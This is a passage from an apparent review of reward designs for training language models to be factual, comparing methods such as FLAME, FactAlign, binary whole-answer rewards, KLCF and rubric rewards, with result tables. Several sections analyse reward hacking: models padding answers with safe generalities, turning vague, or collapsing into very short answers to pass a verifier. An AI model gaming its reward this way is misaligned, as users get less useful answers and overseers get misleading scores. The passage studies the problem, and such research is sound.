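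Lin and colleagues also tested which part of the design protects helpfulness, using the ordinary supervised stage. When they made precision pairs from all prompts, including those that didn't need facts, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, while biography precision rose from 45.0% to 46.8%. Ranking answers by the instruction-following score plus five times precision made almost no difference, with a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1%. In this experiment, limiting the factuality ranking to prompts that needed facts mattered more than how they combined the two scores.

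Sorting prompts reliably is difficult, however. FLAME's classifier labeled a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-seeking, so a verifier that consults Wikipedia would influence how the solutions are ranked. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried a similar way of picking fact-seeking questions out of real chatbot conversations, but found the results so noisy that they switched to synthetic prompts.

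Amatya and colleagues retrained all of the 70B models and confirmed that FLAME improves accuracy, but not that it preserves helpfulness. Biography precision was 2.6 points higher than after ordinary training, about half the published gain. The win rate was 37.7%, far below the published 51.2%. Correcting for length raised it only to 38.6%, so shorter answers explain little of the loss.

Part of the shortfall was already present before DPO. In the original experiment, the factuality-aware supervised stage slightly improved the win rate against the ordinary DPO model, from 27.1% to 29.1%. In the repeat, it lowered the win rate from 26.1% to 19.3%, possibly because Amatya and colleagues left out the examples of grading answers that the original had included in this stage. They also had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, and they trained each model only once. The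 repeat therefore casts serious doubt on the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness, but it can't show whether the method or one of the substitutions caused the loss.

### Mixing in general preference data

To protect helpfulness, *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) adds ordinary preference data to the training set rather than changing the factuality reward. Its method builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses single answers labeled good or bad instead of comparing pairs. An answer to a factual question counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. The method also labels individual sentences as good, but only if the verifier supports every claim in them. The ordinary preference data comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts from many domains with answers from several models. Training runs for three rounds, each using new answers from the updated model.

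Setting K to 100 strongly rewards longer answers, since an answer with 50 supported claims gets only half the possible recall score. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 66.8 claims per answer to 135.1, while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. As a result, F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Helpfulness also rose, from 4.41 to 5.70 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

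Much of that improvement in helpfulness may come from UltraFeedback rather than the factuality data. Gemma-2B had received no preference training, and Huang and Chen report that the general data alone also made it more helpful. The two models that their developers had already tuned for chat are a better test, and their helpfulness hardly changed. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 6.58 to 6.63, and Llama-3-8B went from 7.38 to 7.44.

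The general data was also necessary for factuality. After one round of training, Gemma-2B had an F1@100 of 77.1 with both kinds of data, 68.9 with only the general data, and 61.3 with only the factuality data. The last score was slightly below the model's score before training. Without the general data, its precision also fell to 65.7%, and Huang and Chen found that it often repeated itself.

Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma-2B for three rounds without the general data, and F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. This is consistent with the published result, because Huang and Chen also found no gain without that data. The model Huang and Chen released did improve on its base model in the new tests.

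| Result | Published | Amatya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision compared with ordinary training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign on Gemma-2B with general data: change in F1@100 | +24.8 | not retrained |
| FactAlign on Gemma-2B without general data: change in F1@100 | −0.4 (one round) | −2.6 (three rounds) |
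| FactAlign's released Llama-3-8B model: change in F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |

The two figures for the released model are hard to compare because Amatya and colleagues used a newer version of LongFact that shifts scores by about 19 points. They also measured only factuality for FactAlign, so they did not check its MT-Bench scores.

### Routers, heavier judges and vetoes

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses both routing and a weighted sum. A language model reads each prompt and chooses which checks to run on the answers. The reward is a preference score plus the score from each chosen check, all with a weight of 1. To save time, the factuality check compares two answers and looks for evidence only on the points where they differ. Another check tests explicit requirements, such as a word limit, by generating and running a short program.

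Results from Peng and colleagues show why a preference score needs a fact check. They tested ArmoRM, a model that predicts human preferences, on pairs of answers where one was better. On the hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, it chose the better answer only 34.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They attribute such failures to favoring style and length over accuracy. Adding fact checks run by GPT-4o mini raised the figure to 60.2%. A preference judge can therefore work against the verifier as well as correct it, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave up only a little precision for relevance.

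Peng and colleagues then used DPO to train Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on pairs ranked by the combined reward. The resulting model did better on several standard benchmarks than Zephyr-7B trained on ArmoRM's rankings. But this compares the combined reward with a preference reward, so it doesn't show whether factuality training changes a model's other abilities.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives the judge far more weight than Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do. Its reward adds together a yes-or-no verdict on relevance, the share of claims that can be checked, and the share that match the model's own reasoning, so an irrelevant answer loses a third of the maximum reward. But none of these terms measures whether the claims are true, so the method doesn't show how giving the judge this much weight would trade off against precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*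 adds a preference model's score and a penalty for excessive length to its factuality reward.

Developers of general-purpose and medical models have addressed the same conflict in the opposite way, by adding fact checks to a reward for quality. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, explains that an earlier version learned mainly from lists of criteria for a good answer. Once that version met the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details to score more points, which increased the risk of hallucination. The newer model's training therefore also includes a claim verifier.

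*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward that uses factuality as a veto. For prompts without a checkable answer, the reward is an estimated win rate, but it drops to zero if the answer contains fabricated citations or overconfident claims. In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another, so the gain from padding an answer can outweigh the penalty for irrelevance. With a veto, good writing can't make up for an invented source. But an answer with one invented source gets the same reward as an answer with ten, so the model isn't rewarded for removing only some of them.

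## Scoring the whole answer as right or wrong

The veto in *Step 3.5 Flash* overrides a reward for quality. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues use only the veto. An answer earns 1 if a verifier finds no errors in it, and 0 otherwise. This binary reward has no term for relevance or detail, so if a model trained with it stays helpful, something else must be the cause.

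### From prompt to verdict

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Chen, Asai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to pick out conversations in which the chatbot's answer contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google with that answer and saved web pages from the results, then dropped prompts with fewer than three pages.

At each training step, the model writes eight answers to each of 16 prompts. The software cuts the saved pages into passages of 512 tokens and retrieves the eight that best match the wording of the answer. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, then reads the prompt, the whole answer and the eight passages, and looks for contradictions such as a wrong date or a wrong cause. It is instructed not to count omissions as errors and to pass claims that the passages don't mention. Because one reading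 replaces a separate check of every claim, training runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

The binary reward is therefore stricter than VeriScore about contradictions but far more lenient about claims that are merely unsupported. In human checks by Song and colleagues, search results contradicted only 9 of 144 claims that VeriScore would count as unsupported, which suggests that the difference is large. Under the binary reward, an invented detail about an obscure person can pass if none of the saved pages covers it.

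GRPO turns the verdicts into advantages as before. If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two passing answers each get +1.73 and the six failing ones each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the binary reward provides no training signal for that prompt. Groups with no passing answer are most common on the subjects the model knows least about. If each answer has only a 5% chance of passing, all eight will fail in about two-thirds of groups.

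### Why passing answers keep their relative odds

The ideal model under a KL penalty, described earlier, reweights each of the starting model's answers by exp(reward / β). With a binary reward, that factor can take only two values:

- exp(1/β) for every answer that passes
- 1 for every answer that fails

Passing answers therefore keep the relative odds they had before training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal model becomes the starting model with its failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1. Of all the models that always pass, this "filtered model" has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

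GRPO rescales the rewards before using them, but the ideal model still multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by one factor and those of all failing answers by another. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows this for a version of GRPO without the limit on the size of each update.

This is the main theoretical reason to expect few side effects. If every answer to a request for a poem passes, the reward doesn't push the model to write poems differently. On a factual question, the mix of tones and layouts among error-free answers stays the same. Plain precision also gives every error-free answer the same score, provided the verifier can confirm all its claims. But it gives partial credit to answers with errors, so a model can raise its score by adding safe statements around an error. Amatya and colleagues point out that smoothed precision favors answers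 with more claims when precision is the same, so even error-free answers can get different scores.

Qualities that affect the chance of passing do change, however, including length. In the earlier example, a model has five possible claims about a person, and the claims' chances of being correct run from 0.95 down to 0.3. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to state one, two, three, four or five of them, most reliable first, and that errors are independent. The table shows the effect of keeping only error-free answers.

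| Claims stated | Share of answers before | Chance of no error | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.95 | 34% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.86 | 31% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 | 21% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.30 | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.09 | 3% |

Filtering lowers the average number of claims from 3 to about 2.2. The average number of correct claims falls only from 2.35 to about 2.2, because most of the removed claims are wrong.

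The calculation changes if the model sometimes makes no claims, since an empty or evasive answer also earns 1. Suppose 2% of its answers start out that way. If 56% of the others pass, as in the table, filtering raises the share of answers without claims to only 3.5%. If the subject is so obscure that only 5% of the others pass, the share rises to 29%. Many readers would want a model to say little when it knows little, but a vague paragraph earns the same reward as a frank admission of ignorance.

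### Padding, omission and vagueness

The binary reward removes the incentive to pad. In the earlier padding example, the model added twenty general statements to its three best claims. Each added statement has a 99% chance of passing, but a single failure fails the whole answer, so the answer's chance of passing falls from 60% to 49%.

The binary reward creates a stronger incentive to omit claims than plain precision does. Adding an unusually reliable claim can raise the expected score under plain precision, but no added claim can raise it under the binary reward, however reliable. The binary reward also favors vague answers, since replacing the three facts with five general statements raises the probability of passing from 0.60 to 0.95.

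These calculations are consistent with the filtering result. Filtering removes only the answers that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, so the ideal model still gives specific answers. But that result treats every possible answer separately, whereas a network generalizes across answers. If short answers pass more often on the training prompts, the network may learn to write short answers everywhere, even where it could have given a long one without error.

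### Long answers and open-ended chat

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured the share of unsupported claims in the models' answers to two sets of prompts. One set consists of requests for biographies, and the other, WildHallucination, covers people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. They compared the binary reward with DPO, a VeriScore reward, and a reward from a language model that rates overall quality from 0 to 10. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and the Arena-Hard scores are similarly corrected for style.

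| Model and training | Biography hallucination rate (%) | WildHallucination rate (%) | Average (%) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 |
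| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 81.9 | 50.5 | 66.2 | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 73.4 | 43.9 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 11.0 |
| Quality judge | 82.6 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 42.3 | 11.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 61.1 | 32.6 | 46.9 | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| Binary reward | 46.5 | 28.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 | 12.5 |

The binary reward cut the 8B model's hallucination rate by 24.4 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 39%, which is the figure given in the abstract. The 4B model's rate fell by 28.5 points, a relative reduction of 43%. After training, more than a third of the claims in each model's long answers were still unsupported.

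With whole-answer scoring, the 8B model's AlpacaEval score fell by 0.8 points and the 4B model's rose by 1.3. Their Arena-Hard scores fell by 0.8 and 0.1 points, respectively. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and can't reliably detect changes this small, so the scores are consistent with no effect on chat quality. The VeriScore reward lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, or about 23%, which is far more than sampling error would explain.

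That damage was much smaller in the 4B model, which lost 3.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on Arena-Hard after VeriScore training. The binary reward's advantage over VeriScore in the 8B model is therefore mostly better chat, since its average hallucination rate is only 3.1 points lower, with almost no difference on WildHallucination. In the 4B model the advantage is mostly accuracy, with a hallucination rate 9.2 points lower and an AlpacaEval score 4.6 points higher.

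After training on the quality judge's ratings, both models hallucinated slightly more and did not do noticeably better on AlpacaEval. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score the judge gave by only 0.1.

The binary reward removed more than half the claims in the 8B model's biographies but almost none of the correct ones. Unsupported claims fell from 21.2 per answer to 5.0. This resembles the five-claim example, except that the model lost an even smaller proportion of its correct claims, perhaps because general statements made up for some of the lost facts. Training against contradictions also removed many claims that were merely unsupported. The same lack of knowledge probably produces both, so a model that learns to leave out its shakiest claims will lose some of each.

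Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, but the raw win rate barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the stable raw win rate is better evidence than the length-controlled score that the judge placed little value on the missing text. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues about American states named after royalty, the starting model made errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island, while the trained model avoided them and added relevant examples.

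### How strong the KL penalty has to be

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different values of β, the weight of the KL penalty. At 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. At 0.003, the answers stayed informative.

This is confusing because they also used 0.001 for the 8B model in the main results, and that model kept its chat scores. They don't name the model used in this test, but it was most likely Qwen3-4B, for which they chose 0.003. If so, a penalty of 0.001 was strong enough for the 8B model but too weak to stop the 4B model's answers from becoming very short, even though the two belong to the same family and had the same reward. Anyone using the method on a new model would have to find the right value by trial and error.

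The filtering formula doesn't explain why the two values behave so differently. At β = 0.003, exp(1/β) is already about 10¹⁴⁵, so in theory either setting removes practically every failing answer and leaves the same ideal model. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate takes a β of about 0.23 for a model that starts at 10%, and about 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. The values in use are roughly a hundred times smaller, which corresponds to a target pass rate of nearly 100%.

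Dymetman argues that this demand causes trouble because a real network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly. Training then produces a model that is easier to represent and whose outputs also pass, and the smaller β is, the less its distance from the starting model counts against it. He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols that pass if the first and last match. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't directly copy the first. With β at 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, although the filtered model would give about half its probability to the other six passing sequences. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence.

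A language model is far more flexible than this toy model, so the example shows the mechanism but not how severe the effect would be. Giving short answers may be the language model's equivalent of repeating one symbol, which is easy to learn and usually passes.

Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, a change of style that adds 30 to the KL divergence incurs a KL penalty of 0.03 when β is 0.001. The change increases the net reward if it raises the pass rate by more than three percentage points. When β is 0.003, it has to raise the pass rate by more than nine points. A general shift toward brevity could easily raise the pass rate by more than three points but less than nine.

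With a well-chosen penalty, the two Qwen models didn't shorten their answers enough to lower their chat scores. Chen, Asai and colleagues claim more than this in the lay summary of the paper's 2026 version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, where they write that "models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". Their own KL test shows that a model can cheat by giving shorter ones.

### Which features of the reward matter

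Unlike VeriScore, the binary reward has only two values, ignores unconfirmed claims, and uses a verifier that reads the answer as a whole. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three intermediate designs to see which of these differences matter, and all three lowered chat quality.

The first turned VeriScore into a binary reward by giving 1 whenever the score passed 0.5. The model still responded to the verifier's sensitivity to style. A binary reward also doesn't prevent padding. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 20 fails, but it passes if the model adds three safe generalities.

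Another design still checked claims separately, but its reward was the share that the evidence didn't contradict. This removes the penalty for true but obscure claims that the verifier can't confirm. But an answer with one contradicted claim scores 0.90 if it makes 10 claims and 0.95 if it makes 20, so padding can still raise the reward. The trained model did add correct statements that were less relevant to the question.

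The third design used the same passages and verifier as the binary reward, but the verifier rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the answer contained no factual error. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated more highly. A binary verdict hides most of these style preferences, because two answers with no detected error get the same reward even if the verifier would rate one slightly higher.

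Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the method works because it judges the response as a whole and gives no partial credit. Their tests support the second reason, giving no partial credit, better than the first. They didn't try a reward that checks claims one at a time and gives 1 only if the evidence contradicts none of them. That reward would have the same tolerance for error as theirs, so comparing the two would show whether judging the whole response at once improves the model or only saves computation.

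### The comparison with VeriScore

Chen, Asai and colleagues present their VeriScore baseline as the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but it seems to leave out the relevance term, an important part of that method. They describe the baseline's score as the percentage of correct claims. Their appendix includes the instructions for extracting and verifying claims but none for judging relevance, and their training details don't mention a relevance term.

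Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a relevance judge to their precision reward to keep helpfulness from declining, and it raised their model's win rate by 10.9 points. The 12.5 points that Qwen3-8B lost on AlpacaEval after VeriScore training could therefore reflect a weakness that the full reward had already fixed. The two experiments used different models, prompts and comparison answers, so we can't just add 10.9 points to the baseline's score. Still, the result shows only that the binary reward beats a precision reward, not that it beats the best continuous reward.

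Other differences in the setup also put VeriScore at a disadvantage. The saved web pages came from searches based on a different answer to the same prompt. If the model mentions a true fact that those pages omit, VeriScore counts it as an error, while the binary reward does not penalize it. Training with VeriScore therefore favors common, general statements more than it would with a fresh search for each claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues also report one KL setting per model rather than one per reward, so the VeriScore models were presumably trained with KL penalties chosen for the binary reward.

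The effect of training length is harder to judge. The VeriScore runs stopped after 1,000 steps to limit damage to other abilities, whereas most of the others ran for about 2,000. More training might have lowered VeriScore's hallucination rates further, but it would probably have made chat quality even worse. The 8B model had already lost more than 20% of its score on both chat benchmarks, well past the 10% drop at which training was supposed to stop. An earlier version of that model would probably have lost less chat quality and gained less accuracy.

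The evaluation favors VeriScore in one respect, because Chen, Asai and colleagues measured hallucination with the same instructions for extracting and checking claims that the VeriScore reward used in training, though different models carried them out. The binary reward still produced lower hallucination rates on both sets of prompts and for both trained models, so its advantage in accuracy doesn't come from a measure that resembles its own reward.

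A fairer test of chat quality would restore the missing detail and relevance terms to the reward. *Only Say What You Know* includes a VeriScore reward with both terms among its baselines, alongside the binary reward.

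## Rewarding answers for covering what was asked

Most of the rewards so far don't specify what an answer should contain. An alternative is to reward the model for each item it covers from a list of expected content, but someone has to write that list for each answer in advance.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), a team at Baidu builds the list from facts already in the starting model's knowledge. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have stronger models write the list instead.

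### A checklist of facts the model already knows

KLCF assumes that a model learns its facts in pretraining and that later training mostly affects which facts it states. The Baidu team therefore starts by finding out what the model knows. They show the pretrained model ten example answers, have it answer about 13,000 questions, and check every claim against Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 38 supported claims per question. A language model then removes duplicate and unimportant claims, leaving a checklist of about 11.

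During training, a verifier marks each checklist fact as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. The reward uses three scores:

- Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly.
- Checklist precision is the number of consistent facts divided by the number of consistent and contradicted ones.
- Truthfulness is the average probability that the answer's claims are true, as estimated by a model trained on the starting model's own supported and refuted claims.

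The reward that the team chose is

¼·recall + ¼·checklist precision + ½·truthfulness + 0.1·preference − length penalty

The reward also penalizes answers that break the required format. The preference score, which replaces a KL penalty, comes from a small model that predicts human preferences. The length penalty is zero up to 850 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at 2,048 tokens.

The truthfulness score is necessary because the checklist can't catch a false claim about something that isn't on it. The estimator judged 83% of claims correctly in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones. It needs no searches, so computing the rewards for one training step takes about two minutes, compared with almost 18 for a reward based on FActScore.

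An answer might make 12 claims with an average truthfulness of 0.8, cover five of 11 checklist facts and contradict one. Leaving aside the preference score, adding another checklist fact raises the expected reward if the model's confidence in it is above about 62%. For a fact that isn't on the checklist, the threshold is still 80%, as under plain precision. The detail bonus couldn't set different thresholds for the two kinds of fact.

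Padding still raises the reward, however. Twenty general statements that are each 99% likely to be true would raise the average truthfulness from 0.80 to 0.92. This would add 0.06 to the reward, about as much as covering two more checklist facts, and the answer would probably stay under 850 tokens. Beyond that length, the recall gained from one more checklist fact offsets the length penalty for only about 27 more tokens.

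### Changing the weights

The Baidu team trained Qwen2.5-14B with several sets of weights. LongWiki contains questions based on Wikipedia articles, and an answer gets the full recall score once it has 32 supported claims. For the win rates, GPT-4.1 compared answers with those of the pretrained model, which was again given ten example answers.

| Recall weight | Checklist precision weight | Truthfulness weight | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory-Hard win rate (%) |
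|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 43.5 | 0.661 | – | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 42.4 | 0.678 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 49.0 | 0.695 | 96.4 | 79.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 0.692 | 95.4 | 70.3 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 55.2 | 0.681 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 67.9 | 0.434 | 49.2 | 22.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 72.4 | 0.369 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

Training for truthfulness alone produced the most accurate answers on LongWiki, but they contained far fewer supported claims. Training on the checklist alone produced more supported claims, but precision fell slightly below the starting model's. Training on both rewards with the chosen weights raised precision by 11.7 points without reducing recall.

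The recall term made the largest difference to the win rates. The two models trained without it never reached a 50% win rate against the starting model, even though their rewards included the same preference score. The win rate on LongFact was about 95% whenever the recall weight was at least a quarter.

The truthfulness-only model's losses are harder to explain than they appear from the LongWiki figures alone, because its recall on LongFact and Factory-Hard was slightly higher than the starting model's. A rough calculation from the Factory-Hard averages gives about 15 supported claims per answer for both models, but 16 unsupported claims for the truthfulness-only model and 33 for the starting model. GPT-4.1 still preferred the starting model's answers 85% of the time. Either the judge favored answers with more claims over more accurate ones, or the truthfulness-only model's supported claims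 had become less useful.

The judge's instructions make the first explanation plausible. The team says the verdict is based on factuality and comprehensiveness, but in the printed prompt the judge is asked only which answer most people would prefer. On Factory-Hard, the model with the highest win rate had lower precision than the starting model (26.6% versus 31.4%).

### A pretrained opponent and a chat model

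The 94.6% win rate is against a pretrained model that has only learned to continue text. A model with ordinary chat training might also beat it easily, so the result doesn't show that factuality training makes a chat model more helpful. Since every trained model in the table was compared with the same pretrained model, the differences between weights are more informative than the win rates themselves.

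The Baidu team also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was already tuned for chat. For this model, they dropped the preference score from the reward and used a KL penalty. The trained model beat its starting model in 97.6% of comparisons on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory-Hard. These wins therefore can't be due to a preference model in the reward.

For a chat model, KLCF mainly made answers fuller, with a small gain in accuracy per claim. LongFact recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686, or from roughly 26 supported claims per answer to 44. Precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%, so the number of unsupported claims per answer probably increased too, from about seven to ten. On Factory-Hard, precision rose by just one point.

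One example compares answers to "Who is lawyer Amal Clooney?" The trained model corrected her date of birth, her Oxford college and her American law school. It also turned a three-paragraph answer into eight numbered points followed by sections on her legacy and her critics. Much of the new text would fit almost any prominent human rights lawyer, such as the statement that she works with international legal bodies and non-governmental organizations.

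The team reports response lengths only for training that started from the pretrained model. The 14B model's responses, including its written reasoning, grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, and the team attributes the longer answers mainly to the recall term. The opponent in the judge's comparisons must have written more than 100 tokens per answer, prompted by the ten examples it was given, because its answers contained at least 39 supported claims on average on LongFact. But the win rates have no correction for length.

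Another experiment helps separate specific content from quantity. The team started from a version of the 14B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Reward | LongFact precision (%) | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.0 | 0.403 | – | – |
| FActScore precision | 78.0 | 0.406 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| FActScore precision and number of claims | 75.7 | 0.652 | 70.3 | 61.5 |
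| KLCF | 78.3 | 0.668 | 79.3 | 66.5 |

Rewarding the number of claims increased the LongFact win rate by 41 points. Replacing that reward with KLCF's increased the win rate by another nine points and precision by 2.6 points. So most of the gain in win rate didn't require a list of expected content. By contrast, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that their detail bonus lowered the win rate, but they used a different starting model and judge.

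KLCF's direct evidence on coverage comes from training, where the share of checklist facts covered rose from about 0.4 to 0.75. None of its test measures shows whether the answers covered the right facts. Recall at 32 or 64, for example, counts any supported claim, however minor.

### A rubric for each question

Wang, Yang and colleagues do measure coverage on test questions. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash independently list the information that a good answer needs, and a third model merges the two lists. The resulting rubric has up to 25 points, each marked as required or optional. If an answer covers only some of the required points, its coverage score is

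C = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points)

An answer that covers every required point scores 0.8, plus up to 0.2 for optional points. Optional points add nothing to the score until the answer covers all the required ones.

The reward also uses a grounding score, G. It is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Yang and colleagues compare five rewards:

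| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding with detail and relevance | G + 0.1·log(1 + F) + 0.1·J |
| Rubric only | C |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.5·G + 0.5·C |
| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·J |

Here F is the number of supported sentences, and J is the relevance judge's verdict, as before. The reward with detail and relevance adapts the weighted sum from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues but replaces precision with the all-or-nothing G, so it doesn't test their original design.

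The reward that combined grounding, rubric and relevance gave the best compromise. Under this reward, an answer with one unsupported sentence can score at most 0.5, even if it covers every point and wins the comparison. An answer with no factual statements also gets 0.5 for grounding alone, unless another rule prevents it. The rubric changes the ranking of answers that contain errors, so the model can learn from the flawed answers that covered more. With grounding only, a group of eight flawed answers provides no training signal.

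How much the compromise discourages guessing depends on how likely the rest of the answer is to be free of errors. Suppose a rubric has eight required points, and the judge credits a point whether or not the statement about it is correct. Covering one more point then adds 0.04 to the reward. If the rest of the answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors, the model should add the point only when it is more than 91% sure of it. If that chance is 20%, being 60% sure is enough. Below 8%, any guess raises the expected reward, because the model was already unlikely to earn the grounding reward. The reward therefore encourages caution on familiar subjects but guessing on obscure ones, where the rest of the answer is more likely to contain errors.

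### Results for two small models

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and an 8B Llama model that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, and the rest were ordinary requests from WildChat. For the WildChat prompts, the judge could use its own knowledge to decide whether a sentence was supported.

Grounding, coverage and the number of claims are averages over four sets of factual questions. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt and uses checklists for scoring. The creative-writing figure is a win rate against a fixed model on prompts from Arena-Hard.

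| Model and reward | Grounding | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding with detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
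| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, starting model | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding with detail and relevance | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Rubric only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
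| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

Rewarding grounding alone roughly doubled the share of Qwen's answers without unsupported sentences, but it nearly halved the creative-writing win rate. The 8B model made less than half as many claims per answer, and its CL-bench score fell by about three-quarters. These results come from training that already included a fixed penalty for very short answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues added the penalty after early grounding-only runs with the 8B model, in which answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and kept it in all later training.

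The compromise is the only reward that improved grounding, coverage and both of the other tests for both models. The relevance term seems to matter for creative writing, since combining grounding and the rubric without it lowered both models' win rates. But the 8B model's improvement from 4.6% to 5.8% could easily be chance, because each figure would have a standard error of more than one point with a few hundred prompts. Qwen's rise from 20.8% to 29.2% is much more convincing.

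It is less clear why rewarding factual content should improve fiction. The rubric-only reward gave Qwen its highest creative-writing win rate, 37.6%, and also more than doubled the number of claims in its factual answers. If it also made stories longer and more elaborate, the judge may have preferred them for that reason. Wang, Yang and colleagues don't report story lengths or adjust the win rates for length. Rewarding coverage of explicit requirements could also have taught the model to follow the details of a writing prompt more closely.

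The losses from grounding alone seem to conflict with the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a binary reward, but the model's chat scores stayed almost unchanged in the experiments of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Their reward allowed unconfirmed claims, however, whereas one unsupported sentence makes an answer fail the grounding score. They also tuned a KL penalty for each model, while Wang, Yang and colleagues list no such penalty among their training settings.

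The tests also differ. Arena-Hard prompts are mostly technical, so a loss in creative writing might not appear there, or the reverse. The evidence is consistent with a binary reward being harmless when it is lenient about unconfirmed claims and paired with a suitable KL penalty, but nobody has varied those two features separately on the same tests.

### Less reliable claims, or just more of them

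The rubric-only reward cut Qwen's grounding score from 0.214 to 0.097. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this a collapse, but a score for a whole answer tends to fall as the answer makes more claims, even if each claim is just as reliable.

If each claim in an answer has the same chance q of being supported, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims passes with probability qⁿ. The pass rate and the number of claims therefore give an estimate of q. The table shows this estimate for Qwen on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. The other figures average the verdicts of the study's two judges.

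| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence (%) | Claims per answer | Estimated share of claims supported (%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.7 | 9.5 | 92 | 0.60 |
| Grounding only | 81.3 | 4.6 | 96 | 0.43 |
| Grounding with detail and relevance | 70.7 | 8.9 | 96 | 0.55 |
| Grounding and rubric | 61.0 | 13.8 | 96 | 0.72 |
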